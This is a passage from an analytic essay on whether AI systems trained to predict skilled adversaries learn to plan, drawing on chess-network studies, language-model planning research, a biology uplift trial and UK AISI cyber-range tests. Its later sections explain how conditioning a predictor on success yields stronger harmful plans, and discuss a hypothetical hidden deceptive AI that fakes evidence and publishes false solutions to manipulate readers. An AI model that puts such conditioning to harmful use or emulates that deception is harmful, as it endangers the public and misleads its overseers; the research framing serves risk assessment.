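To predict what an attacker will do next, a system needs to know what the attacker has done, what they want and what they know about the target. Ernesto Damiani, who co-led the Khalifa work, says that AI in cybersecurity is currently limited to immediate tasks such as detecting attacks and guiding the response. Detecting an attack is useful, but it doesn't require predicting the attacker's next move. The Khalifa model predicts broad trends in crime rather than the next move of a particular attacker, so its accuracy isn't evidence about how well AI can predict a capable adversary.

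### Why rare and secretive actors are hard to test

None of these results measures how well a system predicts a rare, skilled person who is trying not to be predicted. One reason is that there are so few cases, since a master thief might commit ten burglaries in a career. Even for snares, the Srepok records contained only 155 positive examples among 43,269 observations over six years, from an unknown number of poachers.

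Ten cases are too few to tell a good predictor from a mediocre one. Suppose a rule of thumb is right about which entrance a burglar will use 40 percent of the time, and an AI system is right in 6 out of 10 burglaries. A system no better than the rule of thumb would do at least that well about 17 percent of the time. Its chance of getting at least 60 out of 100 right would be below one in ten thousand. But researchers can reach 100 cases only by combining burglaries by many thieves, which measures how well the system predicts thieves in general.

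Many outcomes are also hidden. In Rwanda's Volcanoes National Park, rangers recovered 446 snares in 2019 and 2,336 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Inside Rwanda's Multi-Layered Strategy to Curb Poaching* (2026). Officials attribute the rise to wider patrols and better detection, not to more poaching. We can't tell from the recovery figures alone whether they are right. A model that scores well on recorded finds may partly have learned where rangers look.

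Patrols can miss snares, so Kong and colleagues estimate separately how likely a square is to contain snares and how likely a patrol is to find them. Suppose a square has a 30 percent chance of containing snares, and a patrol finds snares that are there 40 percent of the time. If three patrols find nothing, the chance that the square has snares falls to 0.3 × 0.6³ ÷ (0.3 × 0.6³ + 0.7), or about 8 percent. Treating the square as empty would set that chance to zero and count a model's warning as wrong when it might be correct.

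The correction works only if someone can estimate how often searches fail. Rangers can do this for snares by visiting the same square several times, since a find on the third visit suggests that the first two may have missed something. No comparable check exists for a forger whose paintings still hang in museums as genuine. The forgers in the records were all caught, and they are probably less skilled than those who weren't. A system could therefore score well on known forgers and still fail to predict the best ones. It could also predict the best ones better than anyone has been able to show, so the lack of good scores isn't reassuring.

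Language models add another problem, because their training data may contain the answers. If a museum asks a model how thieves would have entered a gallery that was burgled in 2019, the model may repeat news reports of the burglary instead of making a prediction. PAWS and the Khalifa model avoid this because they were trained only on data from before the test period. That is harder to do with a model trained on a huge amount of text, since later articles and books also describe the burglary.

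A cleaner test is to record the forecast and wait to see whether it comes true. The test in Srepok took two months, but a museum might wait decades for a master thief. A museum that took the forecast seriously would also fix the weak point first, so the thief might never try it.

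## What a system must compute to predict a planner

The argument's second premise is that predicting a skilled planner in a new situation, such as a thief in the museum's new wing, takes at least some planning. The poaching maps can't show whether this is true, because a system can predict where snares will be fairly well just by learning where they were found before.

### Planning in reverse

Psychologists had an exact version of this idea well before language models. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, wanted to explain how people who watch someone move can tell what that person is after. They assumed that observers expect others to pursue their goals fairly efficiently, with some mistakes. In their model, the probability that an agent with goal g takes action a is proportional to

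exp(β × Q(a, g))

where Q(a, g) is how well the action serves the goal, and β is how reliably the agent picks the better actions. An agent with a β of zero chooses at random. One with a very high β almost always does the best thing. Baker and colleagues call β the level of determinism, but if Q is what each action is really worth, β is also a fair measure of skill.

Suppose a thief wants a painting, and the museum has three entrances. For this thief, the front door has a Q of 0.2, the loading dock 0.5 and the skylight 0.8. With a β of 5, the three exponentials are e¹ = 2.7, e²·⁵ = 12.2 and e⁴ = 54.6, which add up to 69.5. Dividing each by the total gives a probability of about 4 percent for the front door, 18 percent for the dock and 79 percent for the skylight. With a β of 20, the skylight's probability rises to 99.8 percent.

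The museum usually doesn't know what the thief wants, so it has to use the model to infer the goal from the thief's actions. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given an action is proportional to the probability of the action given the goal, times the goal's prior probability. Suppose the thief might instead want the coin collection, for which the front door is worth 0.8, the skylight 0.5 and the dock 0.2. The museum considers the two goals equally likely. A thief with a β of 5 then tries the skylight and runs off when the alarm sounds. A painting thief would have chosen the skylight 79 percent of the time and a coin thief 18 percent, so the probability that the thief wants the painting rises from 50 to 82 percent.

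The museum then bricks up the skylight. A painting thief would now use the dock 82 percent of the time, and a coin thief 5 percent. Weighting these by the probability of each goal gives 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.05, or about a 68 percent chance that the thief uses the dock. Nobody has tried the dock before, so the museum couldn't have got this forecast by counting past burglaries. Some earlier methods needed a large record of what people with each goal had done. Baker and colleagues replace that record with the assumption that people are roughly rational. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe had already used this approach in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* to predict what an agent does when the obstacles around it change.

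The first experiment in *Action understanding as inverse planning* had 16 people watch dots, described as aliens, move through small mazes with three marked goals. In some mazes, the wall in the middle had a gap. If a dot went around the wall even though the gap was a shorter way to goal B, both people and the model rated B less likely to be its goal. The version of the model that best matched people's judgments allowed the dot's goal to change along the way.

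That experiment is evidence about people, and it doesn't show that any AI system works this way. But the calculation itself supports the premise. To judge whether a thief wants the painting, the observer first has to work out how a thief who wanted it would get in. Inferring a goal from actions therefore includes ordinary planning as a step, and Baker and colleagues describe it as significantly more difficult than planning forwards.

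### What the score rewards

A predictor that can't distinguish the three entrances assigns each a probability of one third, so its log loss is 1.58 bits on every burglary. Using each entrance's value to the thief improves the predictions by an amount that depends on the thief's skill.

| Thief's β | Front door | Loading dock | Skylight | Average loss if the predictor knows the values | Saving over equal thirds |
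|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.58 bits | 0 |
| 1 | 24% | 32% | 44% | 1.54 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 5 | 4% | 18% | 79% | 0.90 bits | 0.69 bits |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.025 bits | 1.56 bits |

Working out the best entrance removes almost all of the loss in predicting an expert thief, but hardly helps in predicting a clumsy one. Training therefore rewards planning ability most when the actors being predicted are the most capable, as long as the predictor can judge the entrances as well as they can. Vinge's principle is about what happens when it can't.

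The formula treats a thief's mistakes as random, but a mistake can also come from a false belief. If the thief avoids the skylight because they wrongly believe it has an alarm, the system still has to plan, but it must use the value the thief assigns to each entrance.

### Being right without planning

A system could also get a low loss by memorizing past behavior. If the same expert has come through the skylight on every previous visit, a predictor that repeats "skylight, 99.8 percent" has the same average loss, 0.025 bits, as one that models the building. Their losses differ only when something changes. If the museum bricks up the skylight, the expert switches to the dock. The memorizing predictor still gives the dock 0.2 percent, so its average loss jumps to nearly 9 bits.

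Rules of thumb are harder to tell apart from planning, because they can carry over to new buildings. A system might have learned that skilled thieves avoid front doors. If it splits nearly all of its probability between the other two entrances, its loss for the expert falls from 1.58 bits to about 1 bit, even though it hasn't worked out a plan for this museum. It might also have learned that thieves like roofs with building work on them, and so predict the expert even better. Such rules fail when the best plan changes but the features they rely on stay the same. If the museum moves the painting to the basement, the roof looks the same, but the skylight may now be the worst way in.

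Baker and colleagues compared their model, which does the full calculation, with a simpler rule that assumes an agent is heading for whatever it last moved towards. The two give similar answers in many mazes and many everyday situations, so the team had to design unusual paths where the answers would differ. We can't tell which method a system uses from a good average score on ordinary cases. Researchers have to change the situation or look inside the system.

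### Does a reward produce the skill?

The table shows what accurate prediction would earn, which is the subject of Yudkowsky's argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (April 2023). Besides the list of prime factors, Yudkowsky considers text that reports things its writer didn't have to foresee. Scientists write the results section of a paper after the experiment, but the model has to predict the results from the description of the method. Other text took its writer far longer to compose than the model has to predict it. A burglar's memoir may describe a plan that took weeks, but the model has to predict the word "skylight" in the same fixed number of steps as any other word.

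The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and other commenters replied that such a reward is little evidence of what a real model will learn. Kulveit gave the example of predicting winning lottery numbers, which nobody has learned to do despite the enormous reward. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* complained that its title is a claim about what the models are, but its examples only show what they are trained to do.

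In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the sharper example of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in a strong code. Playing perfectly would require breaking the code, which is in some sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. A program that wins a third of its games, as random play would, hasn't learned any codebreaking, even though codebreaking would help it win more.

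The coded game and the museum both have three options, so guessing at random among them gives a loss of 1.58 bits in either. In the coded game, partly understanding how to break the code usually doesn't lower the loss, so training gives the model no way to improve gradually. In the museum, just ruling out the front door lowers the loss by about half a bit, and understanding why the skylight is better than the dock removes most of the rest. Training by small adjustments is much more likely to find a skill when each partial improvement lowers the loss, and much of planning seems to be like that.

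Another of Kulveit's points supports the premise. He distinguished a person's random errors, which nobody can expect to predict, from systematic ones, which are often easiest to predict by emulating the process that produced them. A thief's systematic errors are produced by the thief's planning.

Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting it. The loss function doesn't determine which. He suggested comparing a model's direct prediction of how a news story will turn out with its prediction of what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from copying reasoning steps that people wrote down. He expected a sufficiently powerful model to do its most useful thinking in order to predict, but thought AI would transform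 the world well before that point, so in practice the question remains empirical.

In the museum example, a model that copies security consultants' written reasoning would still produce a plan, and the plan could work. But the model would depend on the kinds of steps that consultants write down, unlike one that works the problem out for itself.

### Chess models that outplay their examples

One of the commenters, titotal, proposed a test that would train a model on every human chess game and none played by computers. titotal argued that the model would become very good at predicting Magnus Carlsen but would lose badly to the chess engine Stockfish, because it would be learning to play human chess. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that the order of the text matters. If the records name the winner before the moves, someone could start a record with "White wins" and might get stronger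 play than any human's. titotal answered that the model would still be matching patterns in human games.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran a smaller version of this experiment in *Transcendence*. They trained models to predict the next character in written records of chess games, drawn from about a billion games on the website Lichess. They gave the models no board, rules or player ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The first two reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player they had learned from.

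This worked only when the researchers lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are, so that it nearly always chose the move it considered most likely. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise plays one of six worse moves, with a 10 percent chance of each. An accurate predictor gives the same percentages. If it picks moves in those proportions, it plays as well as the people in its data. If it always picks the most likely move, it finds the best move every time, because the players' mistakes are spread over six different moves. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, a model that picks moves in proportion to its predictions can never play better than the best player it learned from.

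The improvement came mostly from a few positions in each game, because avoiding one bad blunder can decide the result. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by only about 2 percentage points on average but by more than 5 points in some positions.

The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' choices vary less. They found that moves varied less as the rating limit rose, though they could check only common positions. A weak player is a bit like a good player who makes random errors, but a fairly good player falls short of an expert partly because they have never had some of the expert's ideas. Zhang and colleagues write that their results are evidence that a model can remove errors, but not that it can find solutions beyond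 a human expert.

So titotal was partly right, at least about models of this size. By the same reasoning, a system trained on the choices of many amateur thieves could name a better entrance than most of them would choose, provided that they make different mistakes. If they all avoid an entrance because of the same harmless alarm, the system will repeat that mistake. A system can therefore become more skilled at causing harm than most of the people it learned from without doing any planning, but its skill is limited by the good ideas in their choices.

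### A network that predicts a search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that searches through possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest which moves to explore. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies one such network, which learned from the searches of an earlier version. It was trained to look at one position and match the output of the whole search, so it is close to a pure case of a system that learns to predict a planner. Without any search, the network plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

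A network could in principle do this with a very large set of rules, such as one for recognising the geometric pattern of a knight that attacks two pieces at once. To test whether Leela does more than this, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network didn't. They then copied Leela's internal activity for a slightly altered position into its processing of the original puzzle, one board square at a time. If Leela wasn't using the information stored for a square, replacing it should make little difference.

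Leela's choice of first move depended unexpectedly on the square where its second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Disturbing that square in a middle layer of the network typically cut the probability of the correct first move from 50 percent to 13 percent, while disturbing the most sensitive of the other squares cut it only to about 37 percent. Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple program to read the second move from Leela's internal activity, and it was right 92 percent of the time. The same kind of program was right 15 percent of the time on an untrained copy of the network, so the information came from what Leela had learned.

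They also found parts of the network that link the squares a particular piece could move between, some for knights and others for bishops or rooks. Leela uses these parts to work out the consequences of the future move. When the researchers cut the links for the type of piece making that move, starting from the square where it would land, the correct first move became much less likely in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested. Cutting links for other types of piece had little effect.

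This is good evidence for the premise because nobody programmed look-ahead into the network, and training on the results of a search was enough to produce some. However, the puzzles were unusually hard, and the effects were strongest in the many that involved sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues looked at one line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but that this varies a lot by position.

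Look-ahead also doesn't always determine the answer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines whether look-ahead fails in puzzles that Leela "forgets" or works normally and is then overridden. It concludes that learned priors, meaning general expectations about which moves tend to be good, can override it. A predictor of thieves could similarly contain the calculation that leads to the dock and still answer "skylight" because of its learned priors, so a wrong answer wouldn't show that it was unable to find the right one.

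Leela also had a great advantage over a system that predicts criminals, because all its training examples came from a strong planner with a known goal, and its developers could generate as many as they wanted.

### Planning inside language models

Researchers have more recently looked for planning in language models, which learn from much messier examples. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines a model as planning for a word only if an internal representation of that word causes the model both to produce it later and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Being able to read the future word from the model's internal activity isn't enough, because a model that always counted 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass that test without planning.

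Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct continuation is "an accountant", and to write "an" the model needs to have the noun ready. The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" more than 80 percent of the time. In the largest model, they found features that represent "accountant", and switching them off made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, amplifying such features fivefold often helped, even in some of the smaller models. In a similar task about counting dogs, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

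Writing rhyming couplets requires planning more than one word ahead, since the whole line has to lead to its last word. Hanna and Ameisen describe a 2025 study of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which researchers found the word "rabbit" represented inside the model before it wrote the line ending in "rabbit". Changing that representation also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time, but they seldom planned far ahead.

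Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied where a model stores the upcoming rhyme in a couplet. They could read information about the rhyme from the larger models in all three families they tested at the end of the first line, and the signal grew stronger with size. They then replaced the model's internal state at that point with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this made the second line end in the other rhyme up to 63 percent of the time, although the estimate rests on only five pairs of prompts. It had almost no effect in any other model, including one with 70 billion parameters. Those models had the information at the line break but weren't using it. They seem to refer back to the first line's rhyming word when they need it.

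Other work also finds that how far ahead language models plan varies. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that when two models generated random samples, signs of planning fell sharply with distance, then grew stronger as the models' own output accumulated. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), the distance depends on the task. The models in that study also kept more information about correct options they hadn't chosen than about irrelevant ones. A predictor that has to assign probabilities to several entrances would need to keep similar information about the alternatives.

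These results concern what a model works out internally before it writes the next word, and most come from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. They suggest that such a model may rely heavily on rules of thumb when asked for a one-word answer about the new wing. But language models can also write out their reasoning and build on it, which Hanna and Ameisen note is the better-studied kind of planning. A model that first lists the entrances and the guards' likely positions doesn't need to work out the whole plan internally.

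### Few experts, many planners

Even if prediction can teach planning, skilled burglaries are so rare in the training text that they barely affect the average score. Training doesn't give them extra weight either, because it counts every piece of text equally, as Ward A pointed out in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. In a sentence about Nairobi, for example, the model gains as much from predicting an ordinary word as from predicting the city's country, if the two are equally uncertain.

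A model can learn most of the skill from other kinds of planning. Detective stories, delivery schedules and battle histories all involve people choosing means to an end. Suppose that one case in a million is a skilled burglary, that one in a hundred involves some kind of skilled planning, and that being able to rank the options saves 1.56 bits each time. The ability would then save an average of 0.016 bits per case across all planning, ten thousand times as much as from burglaries alone. In the formula, replacing a harmless goal with a harmful one changes g, but the model can compute Q using much of the same knowledge about buildings and people.

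The experiments give this reply some indirect support. The "accountant" feature that helped Qwen-3 choose "an" appears to be the one it uses for accountants in general. The parts of Leela that follow a knight's moves probably also do simpler jobs. Both networks seem to have planned with general-purpose parts, as we would expect if planning carries over to new goals. But neither experiment trained a model on harmless plans and tested it on harmful ones, so neither shows how much carries over.

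What a model learns from ordinary planning probably carries over unevenly to predicting malicious planning. A model can learn from fire drills and cleaning rotas to work out when a corridor will be empty. It is less likely to learn from them what an experienced burglar knows about a particular make of alarm, because that knowledge comes from practice and the people who have it rarely write it down.

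## From a prediction to a usable plan

If the predictor gives a 79 percent chance that a thief will enter the museum through the skylight, someone still has to turn that prediction into a series of steps before a thief can use it. The argument's third premise is that a system able to predict skilled planners can find harmful plans, and part of the fourth is that a user or a scaffold can draw on that ability.

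A user can turn a prediction into a usable plan by sampling, where the predictor writes out one attempt and more likely attempts come up more often. The user can also use conditioning, which means asking the predictor what follows if something is true, such as that the theft succeeded. Or a scaffold can prompt the predictor for only the next step, carry it out, add the result to the prompt and repeat.

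### Supposing that the thief succeeded

Suppose thieves make 1,000 attempts on museums like this one, and most of the thieves aren't very good.

| Kind of attempt | Attempts | Chance of success | Successes | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 900 | 1% | 9 | 39% |
| Competent | 90 | 10% | 9 | 39% |
| Expert | 10 | 50% | 5 | 22% |

Sampling returns a crude plan nine times in ten. Only 23 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, so a sampled plan has a 2.3 percent chance of working. This is true even if the predictor is perfect, because most thieves are unskilled and an accurate predictor reproduces their plans.

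If the user tells the predictor to assume that the theft succeeded, it describes one of the 23 successes, and the chance of getting an expert plan rises from 1 to 22 percent. Many of the other successes were due to luck. A crude thief may have got in because a guard had fallen asleep, and copying that thief would usually fail. If each kind of plan keeps its usual chance of success when someone tries it again, a plan taken from a successful attempt works 0.39 × 1 + 0.39 × 10 + 0.22 × 50, or about 15 percent of the time. Adding a few words to the question therefore gives the user a plan that is more than six times as likely to work as one sampled without the assumption.

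The user can also suppose something more demanding, such as that one crew used the same kind of plan three times and succeeded every time. An expert crew does this 12.5 percent of the time, a competent one 0.1 percent and a crude one once in a million. Experts then make up 93 percent of the crews that fit the description, and the average success rate of plans from all those crews is about 47 percent. Supposing more successes would raise this average toward 50 percent but never above it, because no crew in the example does better than that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes the same limit. If nobody in the world the model is predicting could plausibly do a task at a superhuman level, conditioning won't bring out that level of skill, even if the model has it.

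### Why a likely plan is not the best plan

The probability of a plan given success is proportional to the probability that someone tries it times the probability that it works. A popular plan can therefore be probable given success even if it rarely works. In the table, crude plans account for more of the successes than expert plans, although an expert plan works fifty times as often.

Suppose one thief in ten thousand thinks of a plan that works 90 percent of the time. The plan accounts for only about 0.4 percent of successes, so a user who conditions on success will almost never see it, even if the predictor's estimate of how well it works is exactly right.

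A user who wants the best plan has to ignore each plan's popularity and use the method Bengio described, which is to ask how likely each plan on a list is to work. The user can build the list by sampling from the same predictor many times.

Picking the plan with the highest estimated chance of success also tends to pick the one that is most overestimated. Suppose a list has a thousand plans that each work 10 percent of the time, and the predictor's estimates are typically off by about 3 percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 20 percent, but that plan will still work only 10 percent of the time. So a predictor that is accurate on average can still overestimate the plan the user chooses.

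The estimate can also depend on who usually carries out the plan. If thieves who use the skylight succeed half the time, that may be because only good climbers try it. A beginner who reads the same plan learns the route but still can't climb it.

Posing the question is also difficult. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that a user can condition only on things the predictor could observe, not directly on facts. With a language model, the user supplies text, such as the opening of a news story about a burglary. But a story about a flawless burglary might come from a novel, and a plan in a novel doesn't have to work in real life. The paper suggests adding observations that would be unlikely in fiction, such as reports from several reliable sources, or training the model on text labelled with its date and web address.

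Even then, the user may not get the model's best attempt. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the title of a paper claiming to fully solve AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The model wrote that no single solution exists. When they added words that made the paper look like a technical report from an alignment research group, the model wrote that it was presenting a full solution. They couldn't tell whether the second answer was the best the model could do or just what such a report would sound like.

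Predicting observations can also mislead a user who plans with the predictor directly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* repeats an example from earlier work in which a thief takes a diamond from a vault and puts a screen in front of the camera, so the diamond still seems to be there. A predictor that forecasts only what the camera will show gives the same forecast for this theft as for a night with no theft. If the museum's program chose patrol rotas by that forecast, it could pick one that gave a thief time to put up the screen.

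### A harmless question with a hostile answer

In the cases so far, the person asking wanted a harmful plan. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that someone who doesn't want such a plan could also receive one if the predictor expects hostile AI systems to exist.

Supposing that something happens changes what a predictor infers about the past. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably already there yesterday. Likewise, if you suppose that a text exists, the predictor has to infer who probably wrote it. An exceptionally strong game of chess would almost certainly have come from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a computer in 2022. As AI systems improve, asking for outstanding work of any kind increasingly means asking what an AI would produce.

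Suppose the museum asks for the text of the best guide to museum security that will exist in ten years. The predictor may forecast that an AI will write the guide. If it also forecasts that some AIs will be hostile and good at hiding it, its answer may be its guess at what one of them would write. That guide could give sensible advice on everything except the loading dock, even though the museum asked only for help and the predictor answered the question accurately.

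The paper's example is a full solution to the alignment problem that appears within a year. Human researchers are so unlikely to manage this that the more likely explanation may be a deceptive AI publishing a false solution to manipulate its readers. Suppose the predictor gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile AI already exists in secret and would fake whatever evidence the user asks about. The hostile AI then accounts for about 1 percent of the cases in which the result appears if people have a 1 in 10 chance of producing it themselves, and about 91 percent if they have a 1 in 10,000 chance.

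The figure falls to 50 percent if the AI would fake the evidence only one time in ten, but the pattern is the same. The less likely the supposition, the more the answer reflects cases where trickery made it true. Likewise, if a thief supposes a long enough run of successful burglaries, an invented news story or a corrupt guard becomes a better explanation than skill.

Vinge's principle says that a predictor can't reproduce the exact output of an AI much more intelligent than itself, which limits the danger. *Conditioning Predictive Models* accepts this but argues that the predictor's best guess could still do harm. It compares this to taking advice from a human researcher who is trying as hard as possible to do what a malign superintelligence would do. You shouldn't trust that advice, even though the researcher has only human abilities. By this reasoning, how harmful the answer can be depends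 more on the predictor's skill than on the skill of the AI it is predicting.

### Remedies and doubts

Most of the remedies in *Conditioning Predictive Models* are meant to make a human author more likely than a hostile AI. Users can keep their questions close to the present, when powerful AIs are less likely to exist. They can also suppose that something has held AI back, such as a disaster that destroyed computer chip factories. The paper even considers supposing a nuclear war that leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work.

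These suppositions can't reduce the risk below the probability that a hostile AI already exists, since such an AI could fake the reports of the disaster. Training the predictor only on older text would help, because such an AI was less likely to exist when that text was written. But developers would have to give up recent data, and users could no longer ask about the future.

Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns never to predict an AI's words. If some of that text slips through, the model no longer has a reason to learn that rule. A hostile AI could also get around the filter by persuading people to write what it wanted.

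Another remedy is to split a large task into small questions that a person could plausibly answer in a short time. Users couldn't feed the answers back in as the start of the next question, because a year's worth of research appearing overnight is even less likely than the same research after a year. Asking many questions also raises the risk of a bad answer. If each question has an independent 1 percent chance of returning a hostile AI's output, a hundred questions have a 63 percent chance of returning at least one.

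The paper's fallback is to ask the model for less advanced work. The museum could request a guide that a very good consultant might write this year. A human would then be the most likely author, but the museum would not get advice better than any human could give. Despite these weaknesses, the paper concludes that careful conditioning is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of such models.

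More basically, real models may not work out where a text came from as carefully as the argument requires. The paper's experiments with GPT-3.5 models suggest that those models didn't. One of them often judged newspaper articles with future dates as fake, but it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a story about American midterm elections in years that have none, and one about snow in New York in July. A model this unreliable about dates is unlikely to weigh the chance that a secret AI faked the evidence.

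GPT-3.5 ended one article about the future of AI with a line attributing it to "an AI writer". The paper calls this very concerning, but also mentions that the model's later training may have biased it towards calling itself an AI. When the researchers asked for the author at the beginning of the text, the model answered "Sophia".

These experiments are almost four years old, and newer models are much better at reasoning. But newer assistants have had post-training, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* leaves open whether a model trained on human ratings still counts as a predictor of the world. The risk of an unrequested hostile answer therefore has a clear theoretical basis but little experimental support. A dishonest user can ask for a plan whether or not models give hostile answers unrequested.

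### How far a plan in words is from harm

A malicious actor with a good plan may still have to do physical work to carry it out. Researchers can measure how much AI advice helps with that work by giving the advice to some people but not others and comparing what they achieve. The difference, called uplift, is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the other means available.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that stand in for producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either only the internet or the internet and the leading language models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched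 off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the group with only the internet. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the trial didn't find that AI helped, but the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

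The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models look more useful when partial progress is counted. In the cell-growing task, where most people succeeded, the success rates were 69 percent with AI and 55 percent without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than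 their planned comparison. The results suggest that AI gave a modest advantage that the trial was too small to confirm.

The models had already done very well on written biology tests, so Hong and colleagues looked for reasons the models didn't help more. The models often got technical details wrong, and a beginner may not notice these errors. People in the AI group sent in their first requests for materials sooner, but the two groups got the requests right about equally often. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading. In the cell task, people who used the models more didn't do better.

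An expert's plan works half the time when an expert carries it out, and an expert would also spot a mistake in it. A novice with the same plan, like the beginner in the skylight example, lacks the judgment to spot the mistake and the practical skill to carry out the plan.

The trial may understate what AI can do for a malicious person. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use language models, and they weren't allowed to study outside the sessions or get help from other people. But they had a fully equipped laboratory, and they didn't have to buy materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill in using them are changing.

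### When the model carries out the steps

A written plan stops being useful when something happens that it didn't allow for, but a scaffold can then query the model again. Suppose a task has 32 steps and the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. Its chance of completing all 32 without a mistake is about 3 percent. If it can detect each failure and retry that step once, its chance rises to 72 percent. This assumes that failures do no damage, which is often untrue of a burglary, where the first mistake may set off the alarm. In a computer network that nobody is watching, a failed attempt may only waste time.

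Computer attacks also don't require a person to do physical work, because the steps are commands that a model can write. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' ability to carry out such attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. It built its first range, The Last Ones, because tests of single skills don't show whether a model can link dozens of steps together, as real attacks require. According to AISI figures reported by The Decoder, human experts would need about 20 hours to complete the range's 32 steps.

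| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
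| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that the model got through 22 of the 32 steps on average in April. The improvement from 3 to 6 successes in May isn't strong evidence by itself that the newer version is better. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would lead by at least that much about 18 percent of the time. But AISI reported the same month that the newer version had also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

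The December results are much clearer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while both Astra models solved it in every completed run. Mathur gives the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated technical fault cut one further run short. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in twelve runs out of twelve, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate in this test is probably higher.

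The runs were also cheap enough that an attacker could afford many failures. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

These results support the third premise in one respect. AISI hadn't planted a route for the models to find, so they had to work out their own plan for a network they hadn't seen, much as the museum's predictor would have to if asked about the new wing. But these models weren't pure predictors, and AISI gave them the goal directly instead of asking what an attacker would do. We therefore can't tell from these tests how much of this ability a system trained only to predict would have.

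In some ways, the simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one of its usual protections was off for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, though they still had no login details. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

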